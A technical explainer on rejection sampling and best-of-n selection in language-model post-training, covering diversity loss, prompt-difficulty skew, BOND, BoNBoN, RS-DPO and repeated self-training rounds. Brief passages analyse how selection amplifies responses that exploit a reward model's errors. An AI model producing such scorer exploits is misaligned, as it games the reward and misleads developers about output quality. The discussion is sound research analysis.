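Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling with the reward model used for PPO was about as diverse across prompts as SFT, or more so. They conclude that using a reward model can't by itself explain PPO's loss of across-prompt diversity. This is only partly reassuring for rejection sampling, because their main within-prompt comparison covers only PPO and SFT, and they didn't train a model on the best-of-16 winners.

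Such measures might barely change under best-of-16 because selection may remove only a small share of the entropy over exact texts. If a response's score is unrelated to its probability, best-of-n lowers that entropy by an amount equal to the KL divergence, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. A 40-token summary with one nat of entropy per token has 40 nats in total, so the loss is under 5%. As the poem example shows, a feature such as form can change a lot even when the entropy over exact texts changes this little.

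Kirk and colleagues also tried to restore PPO's diversity by raising the KL penalty. As expected, this lowered performance, but it also lowered within-prompt diversity. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore doesn't necessarily preserve its diversity.

### Distinct solutions and repeated ones

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with checkable answers. They drew up to 100 solutions per problem from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. If several of the remaining solutions used the same list of equations, they counted them as one method and kept only one. They added the selected solutions to the original training data and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the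 combined set.

The number of distinct solutions per problem grew much more slowly than the number of draws:

| n | 7B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

The values at n = 1 exceed one, presumably because the count includes the original solution in the training data. For the 7B model, each of the last two doublings of n increased the number of distinct solutions by about a third.

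Fine-tuning on the solutions from 100 draws raised the 7B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33B model did not improve (54.6% to 54.5%), even though 89 of its 100 solutions per problem were correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the larger model had learned the training problems so well that it kept producing the same few solutions. At a temperature of 1.0, it produced 4.77 distinct solutions per problem instead of 2.78, while the number of correct solutions fell only from 88.7 to 82.4.

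The clearest evidence that repeated solutions add little comes from training without deduplication. This gave the 7B model about 53 correct solutions per problem, ten times the number of distinct ones. Accuracy was similar with and without the repeats, and three of the four models tested did better without them.

Pooling solutions from several models gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem and raised the 7B model's accuracy to 49.3%. But the pool used at least 400 draws per problem, some of them from larger models, so better solutions may account for part of the gain. In the other runs, more distinct solutions also meant more training examples. The experiments show that new solutions help more than repeated ones, but they don't show how much variety helps when the training set size is fixed.

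### Diverse and similar training sets of equal size

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared diverse and similar training sets of the same size. They used fixed rules, rather than a model, to turn the text of each correct solution into a vector describing its steps, such as how often each kind of step occurs and which kinds follow each other. To build the diverse set, they clustered the vectors and, within each cluster, repeatedly added the solution farthest from those already chosen. To build the similar set, they took solutions near the centre of one dense region. They then fine-tuned one model on each set and gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

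A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on the diverse set did much better on a collection of logic puzzles than the other model. On puzzle types absent from SFT, the share of problems it solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other model solved. Each result comes from a single training run.

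The advantage also appeared when one model wrote every candidate, as is usual in rejection sampling. Across ten mathematics benchmarks, training on the diverse set gave pass@8 scores 3.4 to 6.2 points higher, depending on the size of the training set.

However, the similar set is a deliberately weak baseline. In a further test on three public collections of solutions, Zhang, Wu and Li compared their method with random selection and other diversity measures. Their method did better in every comparison, with relative gains in mean score of 1.2% to 10.8%. Compared with similar sets from the same collections, its average accuracy in mathematics was 4.9 to 18.5 points higher. The two ranges use different units and benchmarks, but they suggest that a narrow training set lowers performance more than an unusually diverse one raises it.

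Variety may help mainly by preparing the model for reinforcement learning. GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt, so it learns nothing from their outcomes if all of them succeed or all fail. With $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Two policies with the same 50% accuracy can differ in how often eight attempts at a prompt give a mix of right and wrong answers. A policy that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest gives no mixed results, while one that solves every prompt half the time gives them 99% of the time. Zhang, Wu and Li checked 64 mathematics prompts before reinforcement learning and found mixed results on 54.7% of them after diverse SFT and 46.9% after similar SFT. That is a difference of only five prompts, so it is weak support for this explanation.

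Losing variety on some prompts may also reduce it on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied on questions it had solved, its answers also became less varied on questions it hadn't solved. SFT on selected responses could plausibly have the same effect, although that experiment didn't test it.

The training experiments in this part indicate that variety matters, but they all filter by correctness or reward it, so they don't measure how much variety a reward model removes. A developer can estimate that loss before any training by using the measures above to compare the winners with one random candidate per prompt.

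### Why some rules favour easy prompts

Top per prompt gives every prompt one example, so the training set has the same mix of prompts as the original collection. A threshold or a top-overall rule changes the mix. Suppose a developer draws ten candidates for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps every response that scores above 1.5. The scores for each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is lower for harder prompts:

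| Prompts | Mean score | Responses kept | Share of training set | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 1 | 1,851 | 90% | 585 |
| 300 medium | 0 | 200 | 10% | 150 |
| 100 hard | −1 | 6 | 0.3% | 6 |

Hard prompts make up a tenth of the collection but only 0.3% of the training set. Keeping the top 2,057 responses overall would give almost the same result. The share of hard prompts falls so steeply because a threshold lies further out in the tail for a hard prompt, where a bell curve drops fastest.

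A strict filter after selection can also shift the data toward easier prompts, even if the developer took the top response for every prompt. For Llama 3, Meta had earlier versions of the model score coding examples, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. This restored the balance between quality and difficulty and gave the best results. Meta published no figures for the drop or the recovery.

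Selecting with a verifier also skews the data towards easy prompts if the developer keeps every correct answer. With 16 draws, a problem the policy solves 80% of the time yields about 13 correct answers on average, and one it solves 2% of the time yields about 0.3. Tong and colleagues' DART-Math corrects this imbalance by collecting a fixed number of correct answers per problem, and a second version collects more for harder problems. Collecting $k$ correct answers to a problem with pass rate $p$ takes $k/p$ draws on average, so four answers take 5 draws at a pass rate of 80% and 200 at 2%.

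Extra draws on hard problems may also collect more faulty reasoning. Suppose 1% of attempts at any problem reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If another 80% reach it through sound reasoning, about one in 81 accepted answers has faulty reasoning. If only 2% do, the share rises to one in three. A quota for hard problems therefore relies more on the verifier than drawing the same number of candidates for every problem.

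Other developers leave out the hardest prompts on purpose. In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan robot actions. They ran the base model several times on each prompt, then kept the prompts it sometimes solved and a limited share of those it always solved. They excluded the prompts it never solved from SFT, to avoid tasks far beyond the model's ability, and used them later in reinforcement learning. Unlike Meta's filter, this method reuses the hard prompts at a later stage and also limits the easy ones.

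A developer can also change the weights in the loss and leave the data alone. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, consider a model that will get $k$ attempts at each problem. If it gives the correct answer probability $p$, they multiply that example's contribution to training by

$$\frac{k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}.$$

For four attempts, the factor is 0.27 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.985 at $p = 0.01$, so training concentrates on problems the model would otherwise miss. With the loss set for 64 attempts, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 67.6% of competition problems within 64 attempts, compared with 59.8% after ordinary SFT. But its single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. This trade-off suits a model that generates candidates for another round of selection better than one that gives users a single answer. These results come from training on reference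 answers, so the method's effect on answers selected by a reward model is unknown.

Selection can also change the mix of behaviours. In *CacheRL*, tool calling dropped after training on the curated attempts alone. Comparing the average number of calls before and after GPT-5 scored the attempts would show how much of the shortage came from the scoring and how much from the earlier cap on calls.

### Keeping more variety

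Keeping several winners per prompt is the simplest countermeasure, but it lowers the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 candidates scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, while the top four average 1.20. The four may also be near-copies, and in the poem example they will often all be quatrains. A developer who can tell the kinds of answer apart could instead keep the best of each, much as Yuan and colleagues kept one solution per list of equations. In the poem example, 16 candidates include at least one limerick 81% of the time. Whether to keep it depends on whether it scored low because it is a bad poem or because the reward model gives limericks low scores regardless of quality.

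Meta deduplicated Llama 3's training data by clustering conversations, using vectors from a small language model called RoBERTa. This removes repeated content and frees space for other examples, but it can't bring back a kind of answer that selection has removed. It might also keep 870 quatrains if they were about different subjects. Meta also sorted the examples in each cluster by quality and difficulty, which favoured harder ones.

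Capping the number of responses kept per prompt limits how many examples each easy prompt contributes, but it doesn't add any from prompts where no candidate was selected. In the threshold example, a cap of one response per prompt lowers the easy prompts' share from 90% to 79%, and hard prompts still make up under 1%. Drawing 100 candidates per prompt with the same cap would cover 46 of the hard prompts and raise their share to about 5%. Keeping the top response from every prompt takes much less compute, but it works only if those responses are good enough to learn from.

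More varied candidates give a developer more to choose from, and pooling several models can add variety, as can raising the temperature. Zhang, Wu and Li compared SFT on puzzle solutions from one model with SFT on the same number of solutions from twelve. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on solutions from twelve models scored about 18 points higher in pass@64 on other puzzles. Increasing the number of puzzle types in the data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points. The twelve-model result is weaker evidence for diversity than their single-model comparison, because the choice of models can change the quality of the solutions as well as their variety.

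*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes a way to vary the candidates of a single model. It adds a few random vectors to the prompt, with new ones for each draw. Unlike a change in temperature, this can change which token is most likely at the start of the response. The test used 32,737 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model had solved at most once in four attempts, with eight draws for each:

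| | Ordinary sampling | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that were correct | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| Problems solved at least once | 23.8% | 49.7% |
| Average accuracy after SFT | 42.1% | 43.8% |

Before SFT, the model averaged 40.3% on the same five benchmarks. None of the evaluations used the random vectors. The table can't show how much of the improvement came from variety, because the second training set was also larger. Individual attempts for it were three times as likely to be correct, so it had about 46,000 solutions, compared with about 14,500 in the first. A gain of 1.7 points is modest for three times as much data covering twice as many problems.

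Mixing in unselected data preserves kinds of answers that selection would remove. In the poem example, using best-of-four for half the requests and a random candidate for the rest gives 2.7 effective forms, with limericks at 5%. Using best-of-two for every request raises the average score slightly more, by 0.56 standard deviations instead of 0.51, but leaves 2.4 effective forms and limericks at 1%. Mixing is the better choice when rare kinds of answers matter, although half the training set is then not selected for quality.

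*CacheRL* used this remedy for its loss of tool calls. The curated attempts and the original data together averaged about 7.1 calls per attempt, not far below the original data alone. *CacheRL* reports that combining them restored the variety of tool use and kept the better answers, but it gives no tool-calling rate for the model trained on the combined data.

Failed attempts can also be useful if the training example shows that they failed. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, joined selected wrong solutions to a correct one, with a prompt to reflect between them. They included more errors for problems where errors were frequent and varied, and used only the correct solution where errors were not very informative. The method beat ordinary rejection sampling on several mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems. It needs a verifier to identify wrong solutions,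 because a reward model may give a correct answer a low score just for being short or plain.

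## What a model learns from selected responses, in one round and in several

If fine-tuning on the selected responses worked perfectly, a single response from the new model would be as good, on average, as the best of n from the old one. Real training falls short of this by an amount that depends on the loss function, the number of prompts and whether training uses the rejected candidates.

### Imitating the best-of-n policy

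The winners are samples from the best-of-n distribution, $\pi^{(n)}$. The average SFT loss on them is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(n)}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H\big(\pi^{(n)}\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The first term, the entropy of the best-of-n distribution, doesn't depend on the model being trained, so training can reduce only the second term, which is zero when the model matches best-of-n exactly. SFT on winners therefore trains the model to imitate the best-of-n policy by maximum likelihood.

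For the earlier prompt, the policy gives the poor, fair and good answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-four selects them 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4% of the time. The old policy's average loss on the selected answers is 1.13 nats, and a model that matched their distribution exactly would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

In practice, the developer usually has one winner per prompt. About two times in three, the training set's only answer to this prompt is the fair one, and the loss on that example is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of one. The model can learn to prefer good answers only by generalising from other prompts where the good answer won.

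The signal in each example is also weak. Suppose a policy's responses have 300 tokens and an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, or 150 nats in all. Best-of-16 moves the distribution by at most 1.84 nats, so only about 1% of the loss on a winner reflects selection, and the rest comes from incidental choices of wording. The same bound gives a rough check for memorisation. If the candidates came from the policy itself at temperature 1, training can't lower the average loss on new winners by more than 1.84 nats per response, so a larger drop on the training examples means that the model is memorising them.

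Dong and colleagues' RAFT runs show how far a trained model can fall short of best-of-32 selection. The best of 32 responses from their starting model averaged a reward of 3.43, but single responses from the trained model averaged only 2.29, even after at least ten rounds. A model that reproduced best-of-32 selection exactly would have averaged about 3.43 after the first round, though the two figures may come from different prompts.

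Rejection sampling teaches a model about its mistakes only indirectly, because training never uses the rejected responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* argues that it teaches the model nothing about them. This is true of each example, but the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so making the selected responses more likely makes the others less likely. With unlimited data, SFT on the selected responses would still find the best-of-n policy, but it uses data inefficiently. Compared with the old policy, best-of-four makes a typical selected response 1.9 times as likely and a typical worst candidate about 1/130 as likely. The developer has already generated and scored the worst candidate, yet SFT makes such responses less likely only by training on the selected ones.

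### Methods that target best-of-n directly

BOND, a method that Sessa and colleagues developed for Google's Gemma models, adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction. For continuous scores, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\ln u(y)] - \ln n,$$

where $u$ is the quantile of a response's score among the old policy's responses. Minimising it is the same as solving the RLHF objective with $\ln u$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. The new model generates responses, and the developer estimates each one's quantile by counting how many of the old policy's samples score lower.

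The reward is −4.6 at the 1st percentile, −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th percentile. It therefore penalises bad responses heavily but differs little between good and excellent ones. The penalty supplies information about bad responses, which SFT on winners lacks. BOND's objective is a weighted sum of the two divergences, so it combines SFT on winners with reinforcement learning.

BOND also works in stages, with a small n and a reference policy that follows the model as it improves. Taking the best of n from a policy that already matches best-of-n gives best-of-$n^2$, so two perfect stages with four candidates each are equivalent to best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma models trained with BOND did better on several benchmarks than models trained with other RLHF algorithms.

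BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues' paper on the best-of-n policy, needs no new samples during training. It uses the best candidate $y_b$ and the worst candidate $y_w$ for each prompt. If a model matches best-of-n exactly, the gap

$$g_\theta = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

has a known average,

$$g^* = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

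which is 5.5 nats for four candidates and 49.8 for 16. BoNBoN's loss adds the squared difference between $g_\theta$ and $g^*$ to the usual SFT loss on the winner. The target stops training from pushing the two responses apart indefinitely. Gui and colleagues report that the trained model's responses were much preferred to the base policy's, with little change in other traits.

Both methods reproduce the reward model's ranking, including its errors, more closely than SFT does. If an exploit scores highest in 3% of sets of 30 candidates, a model that matches best-of-30 exactly will produce it 3% of the time. Matching the ranking less closely may even help when the score is unreliable.

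### SFT on winners as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's own responses, whereas SFT raises the probability of a fixed set. Qin and Springenberg argued in 2025 that SFT on filtered data nevertheless maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The argument uses the inequality $z \geq 1 + \ln z$. If rewards are never negative, then

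$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, r\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r \ln \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

If the verifier gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the right-hand side depends on the trained model only through its average log-probability on correct responses, which SFT on the filtered data maximises.

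The bound is exact at the start of training and loosens as the model moves away from its starting point. Suppose training raises a problem's pass rate to 80% and keeps the relative shares of the correct responses. The bound then guarantees a pass rate of 73% if the model started at 50%, but only 31% if it started at 10%. Drawing new responses from the current model makes the bound exact again, which is one reason to train in several rounds. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found that sampling from the current model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint. Qin and Springenberg weight the examples to keep the bound tighter.

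The same steps work for a reward model if we replace $r$ with $u^{n-1}$, the chance that a response outscores n − 1 fresh responses from the old policy. SFT on best-of-n winners then maximises a lower bound on the average of this chance over the new model's responses. For n = 16, the average is 6% before training and 52% for a model that matches best-of-16.

Reinforcement learning can also use every candidate. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. For the four answers about the sky, the average score is a natural baseline:

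| Candidate's score | Weight in SFT on the winner | Weight in REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −1.3 | 0 | −1.9 |

REINFORCE directly lowers the probability of the answer about the ocean. It also lowers the probability of the two-word answer, which is correct, so the model learns from more of the reward model's correct scores and more of its mistakes than it would under rejection sampling.

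*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) compared RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, with GRPO, which also trains on wrong ones. A verifier scored the responses to maths problems, so the rewards had none of a reward model's errors in judging quality. RAFT performed nearly as well as GRPO. It improved faster at first, but the entropy of its responses fell quickly and GRPO later overtook it. Training on wrong responses seems to have preserved some variety. The paper also found that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts whose responses were all wrong, rather than from how it normalises rewards.

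These results support rejection sampling as a strong, simple baseline when training is short. They are weaker evidence about training with a reward model, where a low score doesn't prove that a response is bad.

### Rejected candidates as preference pairs

DPO offers a cheaper way to use the rejected candidates, by pairing them with better ones. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, drew 16 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after SFT. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and they kept every pair for which

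$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_j) - r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right) > \eta.$$

With $\tau = 1$, a threshold of $\eta = 0.85$ requires a score difference of at least 1.73. Among the four answers about the sky, two pairs qualify, and the answer about the ocean is the worse response in both. At $\eta = 0.80$, the required difference is 1.39 and four pairs qualify.

They compared this rule with simpler ones on 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 judged the trained models on MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions and on 300 questions from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model beats an older OpenAI model.

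| Training after the first SFT stage | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| SFT on the best of 16 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO, best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| DPO, all pairs above η = 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% |

SFT on the winners didn't help here. It did much better on WebGPT's questions with the same reward model, scoring 5.23 and 71.0%, compared with 5.35 and 74.9% for RS-DPO. Khaki and colleagues suggest that their SFT run overfitted, and that a randomly chosen rejected response is sometimes too good to be a useful contrast.

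The advantage of RS-DPO's pairing rule is less certain than DPO's advantage over SFT. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap between the two best DPO runs in the table could be noise. RS-DPO also used more than three times as many pairs. When Khaki and colleagues reduced its data to 10,300 pairs at a threshold of 0.90, its MT-Bench score was 5.37, almost the same as the 5.34 from pairing the best response with the worst.

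### Choosing the rejected response as n grows

A larger n widens the score difference between the two responses in a pair, especially if the developer always rejects the worst candidate. With normally distributed scores, the average difference in standard deviations is:

| n | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

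The reward model is less likely to have ranked a pair of responses wrongly when their scores are far apart. But a wide difference can also make the comparison too easy, because a model that can tell an excellent answer from a terrible one may still be unable to tell a good answer from a fair one.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when training a reward model, a larger n increases the differences in the learned reward, so estimation errors are less likely to reverse a ranking, but the comparisons cover fewer kinds of response. If the best response is paired with a random one, nearly all comparisons eventually involve the very best responses as n grows. If it is paired with the worst, the comparisons eventually involve only the two extremes, and the data contain little about the responses in between.

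The best n therefore depends on the number of comparisons. In a test on general prompts with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2,048 comparisons with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with two each. The 16-candidate dataset needs a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses, about 33,000 instead of 16,000. The larger n is a good choice when humans supply the labels, but a smaller n with more prompts is often better when a reward model supplies them. Rejecting the worst candidate helped most when there were few comparisons and made little difference when there were many.

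Pukdee and colleagues stop at the reward model and don't measure the effect on a policy. Pace and colleagues' West-of-N, which pairs the best candidate with the worst, also uses the pairs to improve a reward model. But the mathematics has a consequence for DPO. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the policy, the learned reward approaches $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ plus a constant. DPO treats $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its reward, so with unlimited data it would give

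$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, u^{(n-1)/\beta}.$$

This is the best-of-m policy with $m = 1 + (n-1)/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, DPO would match best-of-n. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Khaki and colleagues used, pairs from 16 candidates would push the model towards best-of-151.

In practice, both responses come from the same batch of candidates, and there is no such limit. The higher-scoring response wins every comparison, so DPO can always lower its loss by making that response more likely relative to the other. How far this goes depends only on the model's capacity and the length of training. A developer who switches from SFT on winners to DPO on the same candidates therefore also changes the strength of selection, even if n stays the same.

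### Rejection sampling before DPO

A developer can also run both methods in sequence, as in the three-stage pipeline of *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. The task is to predict the product of a chemical reaction, and a verifier accepts only an exact match, so there is no reward model. The models first learned from reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi K3. They were then trained with SFT on their own correct responses, from eight attempts per reaction, and finally with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

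| Stages completed | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher SFT | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Teacher SFT, rejection sampling | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| Teacher SFT, DPO | 37.1% | 78.8% |
| Teacher SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

Skipping rejection sampling left only 7% fewer preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the smaller model's 5.7-point drop. The larger model's 0.8-point drop is weak evidence of a real effect, because its p-value is 0.026 before any correction for multiple tests and each configuration had only one training run.

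The models may have differed because the 27B model could already solve most of the training reactions. After teacher SFT, 86% of its attempts were correct, compared with 17% of the 8B model's. The 27B model solved 65% of the reactions in all eight attempts, so it learned nothing new from most of its correct responses. The researchers shifted its data towards reactions it solved only some of the time, but the stage still added just 0.3 points. A developer can measure these pass rates before deciding whether to run the stage.

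The smaller model's gain from rejection sampling is also more robust to stricter scoring than its gain from DPO. The original scorer accepted answers even when the model hadn't closed its reasoning section. Under a stricter rule that required the section to be closed, the 8B model went from 26.2% to 34.5% with rejection sampling, and DPO then added only 0.4 points.

Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving reactions that the model could already solve some of the time. Between teacher SFT and the end of training, the 8B model's single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4. For most types of reaction, the most common of nine answers from the teacher-trained model worked at least as well as a single answer from the final model. Training a model to imitate best-of-n should have this effect,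 because selection can only increase the frequency of responses the model already produces.

### Repeated rounds

If a model copied best-of-n perfectly in each round, the quantile formula would give $u^n$ after one round and $u^{n^t}$ after $t$ rounds, so three rounds with ten candidates per prompt would equal best-of-1,000. In the earlier example where one response in 1,000 exploits the scorer, average quality is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean at n = 10 but slightly below it at n = 1,000. A developer who keeps n small can therefore still reach the harmful range by repeating the process with the same reward model.

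Real models learn only part of the best-of-n shift in each round, so the shift compounds more slowly. A developer can also update the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta collected new human comparisons as the chat model changed, so that the reward model's training data included responses like the ones it had to score.

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of the chat model after SFT, called RLHF-V1 to V5. They used only rejection sampling until V4. After that, they applied PPO to the resulting model before sampling from it again. They don't report an experiment that separates the effects of the two methods.

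Touvron and colleagues at first trained each version of their model only on selected responses from the one before. The models kept improving overall, but V3, trained only on V2's responses, was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. They then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data, which they say fixed the problem and improved performance considerably. They give no figures for either change.

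The loss may have occurred because Meta started every new version from the base model, so each version could learn an assistant's habits only from the responses in its training set. If few of V2's winning responses rhymed well, V3 had few good examples of rhyming to learn from. Adding responses from V1 would restore those examples, and Meta already had them. However, an older response may have been chosen using a weaker reward model, so it seems sensible to score it again before reusing it.

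### Forgetting what selection doesn't reward

Several rounds of selection can also damage abilities that the prompts don't exercise. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tracked a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model through repeated rejection sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translating French into English and at reading comprehension. Its performance on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

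The researchers tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and keeping the outputs close to the old model's. All of these reduced forgetting, but they also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the models before and after training,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}},$$

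where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the training to keep. This requires no further training, so a developer can test many values of $\alpha$ and choose among them.

Mixing in pretraining text worked less well. Even with four times as much pretraining text as selected responses, it did worse than averaging on two of the three groups of benchmarks. The added text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it could refresh very little of what the model had learned. Adding responses selected in earlier rounds may have worked better for Llama 2 because the aim was narrower: to restore particular skills of earlier chat models.

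### Keeping exploration alive

Rejection sampling needs varied candidates, but training on the selected responses tends to make the next round's candidates more alike. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this over nine rounds of training on competition maths problems. They drew 32 responses per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and kept either all the correct ones or only those that also scored well under a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution.

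| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Nine rounds, correct answers | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Nine rounds, correct answers and step scores | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% |

Selecting by correctness alone improved the model's accuracy on single attempts but lowered the share of problems it could solve at all. Adding the process reward model prevented this decline. Zeng and colleagues suspect that filtering by final answer makes the reasoning more uniform, while scoring each step favours good solutions of several kinds. A reward model that gave higher scores to one style could instead reduce this variety.

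B-STaR adjusts the sampling temperature and the reward threshold before every round. It tries several settings on 600 problems and gives each problem a balance score,

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\, 1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of responses kept, $n'$ the number of those that are correct and distinct, and $n^*$ the number of good responses wanted per problem. With $n^* = 8$, keeping two responses that are both correct scores 0.25, because there are too few. Keeping 64 of which 16 are correct also scores 0.25, because most are wrong. Keeping ten of which eight are correct scores 0.8. The method uses the settings with the highest average.

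In B-STaR, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, while the threshold hardly changed. Early on, the model needed a low temperature to find correct solutions. Later it found them easily, and a higher temperature restored some variety. Touvron and colleagues saw a similar rise in the best temperature after RLHF. B-STaR beat the best fixed settings that Zeng and colleagues found by searching. The gain was smaller for a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved 29.2% of problems in one attempt with B-STaR and 28.2% with the best alternative.

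The balance score requires a verifier to count correct responses. A developer with only a reward model could still compare temperatures each round by the scores and diversity of the selected responses, but not by how many responses are good.

### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach and colleagues worked out in 2024 what happens if a model trains on its own selected output indefinitely. They assume that in each round, people or a reward model choose one of several generated samples, with higher-reward samples more likely to be chosen, and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen samples. They prove that the average reward rises to its maximum and that the model ends up producing only samples with that reward, losing even those with slightly lower rewards.

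Real data prevent this collapse if every round includes a fixed share of them. In the earlier example, a policy writes rhyming quatrains for 40% of poem requests and the reward model always ranks them first. Suppose each round uses best-of-four and the model copies its training set exactly. The share of quatrains changes as follows:

| Round | Selected poems only | 20% of poems from the original mix |
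|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 87% | 78% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 88% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 88% |

With the original poems mixed in, the process settles at 88% quatrains and 2% limericks. Without them, every form except quatrains has practically vanished after two rounds. In this example, the added poems can be model-written and still preserve variety, but they must come from outside the loop, because poems from the latest model would shift along with it.

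The theory assumes that each model learns its training distribution perfectly, so collapse is faster in the theory than in practice. Ferbach and colleagues also trained image generators and found that repeated selection amplified the reward model's biases. A bias too small to matter in one round can therefore become a serious problem after several.

### Learning from a larger model or from itself

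Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on selected responses from the 70-billion-parameter model, combining selection with distillation. This let the smaller models learn from responses they might rarely or never have produced themselves. Touvron and colleagues left measuring the size of this effect for later work. Dong and colleagues' test with GPT-Neo suggests that it can be large, since GPT-Neo improved more when trained on LLaMA-7B's selected responses than on its own.

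Meta used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate coding data. Training on this data considerably improved the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The 405B model, the largest in the family, had no stronger model to learn from, and training it on its own data didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote a solution and unit tests, and the system checked the program for errors and ran the tests. If something failed, the model received the error messages and revised its answer. Meta kept only the conversations that ended with a program that passed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The feedback showed whether the code worked, which the 405B model's own samples did not.

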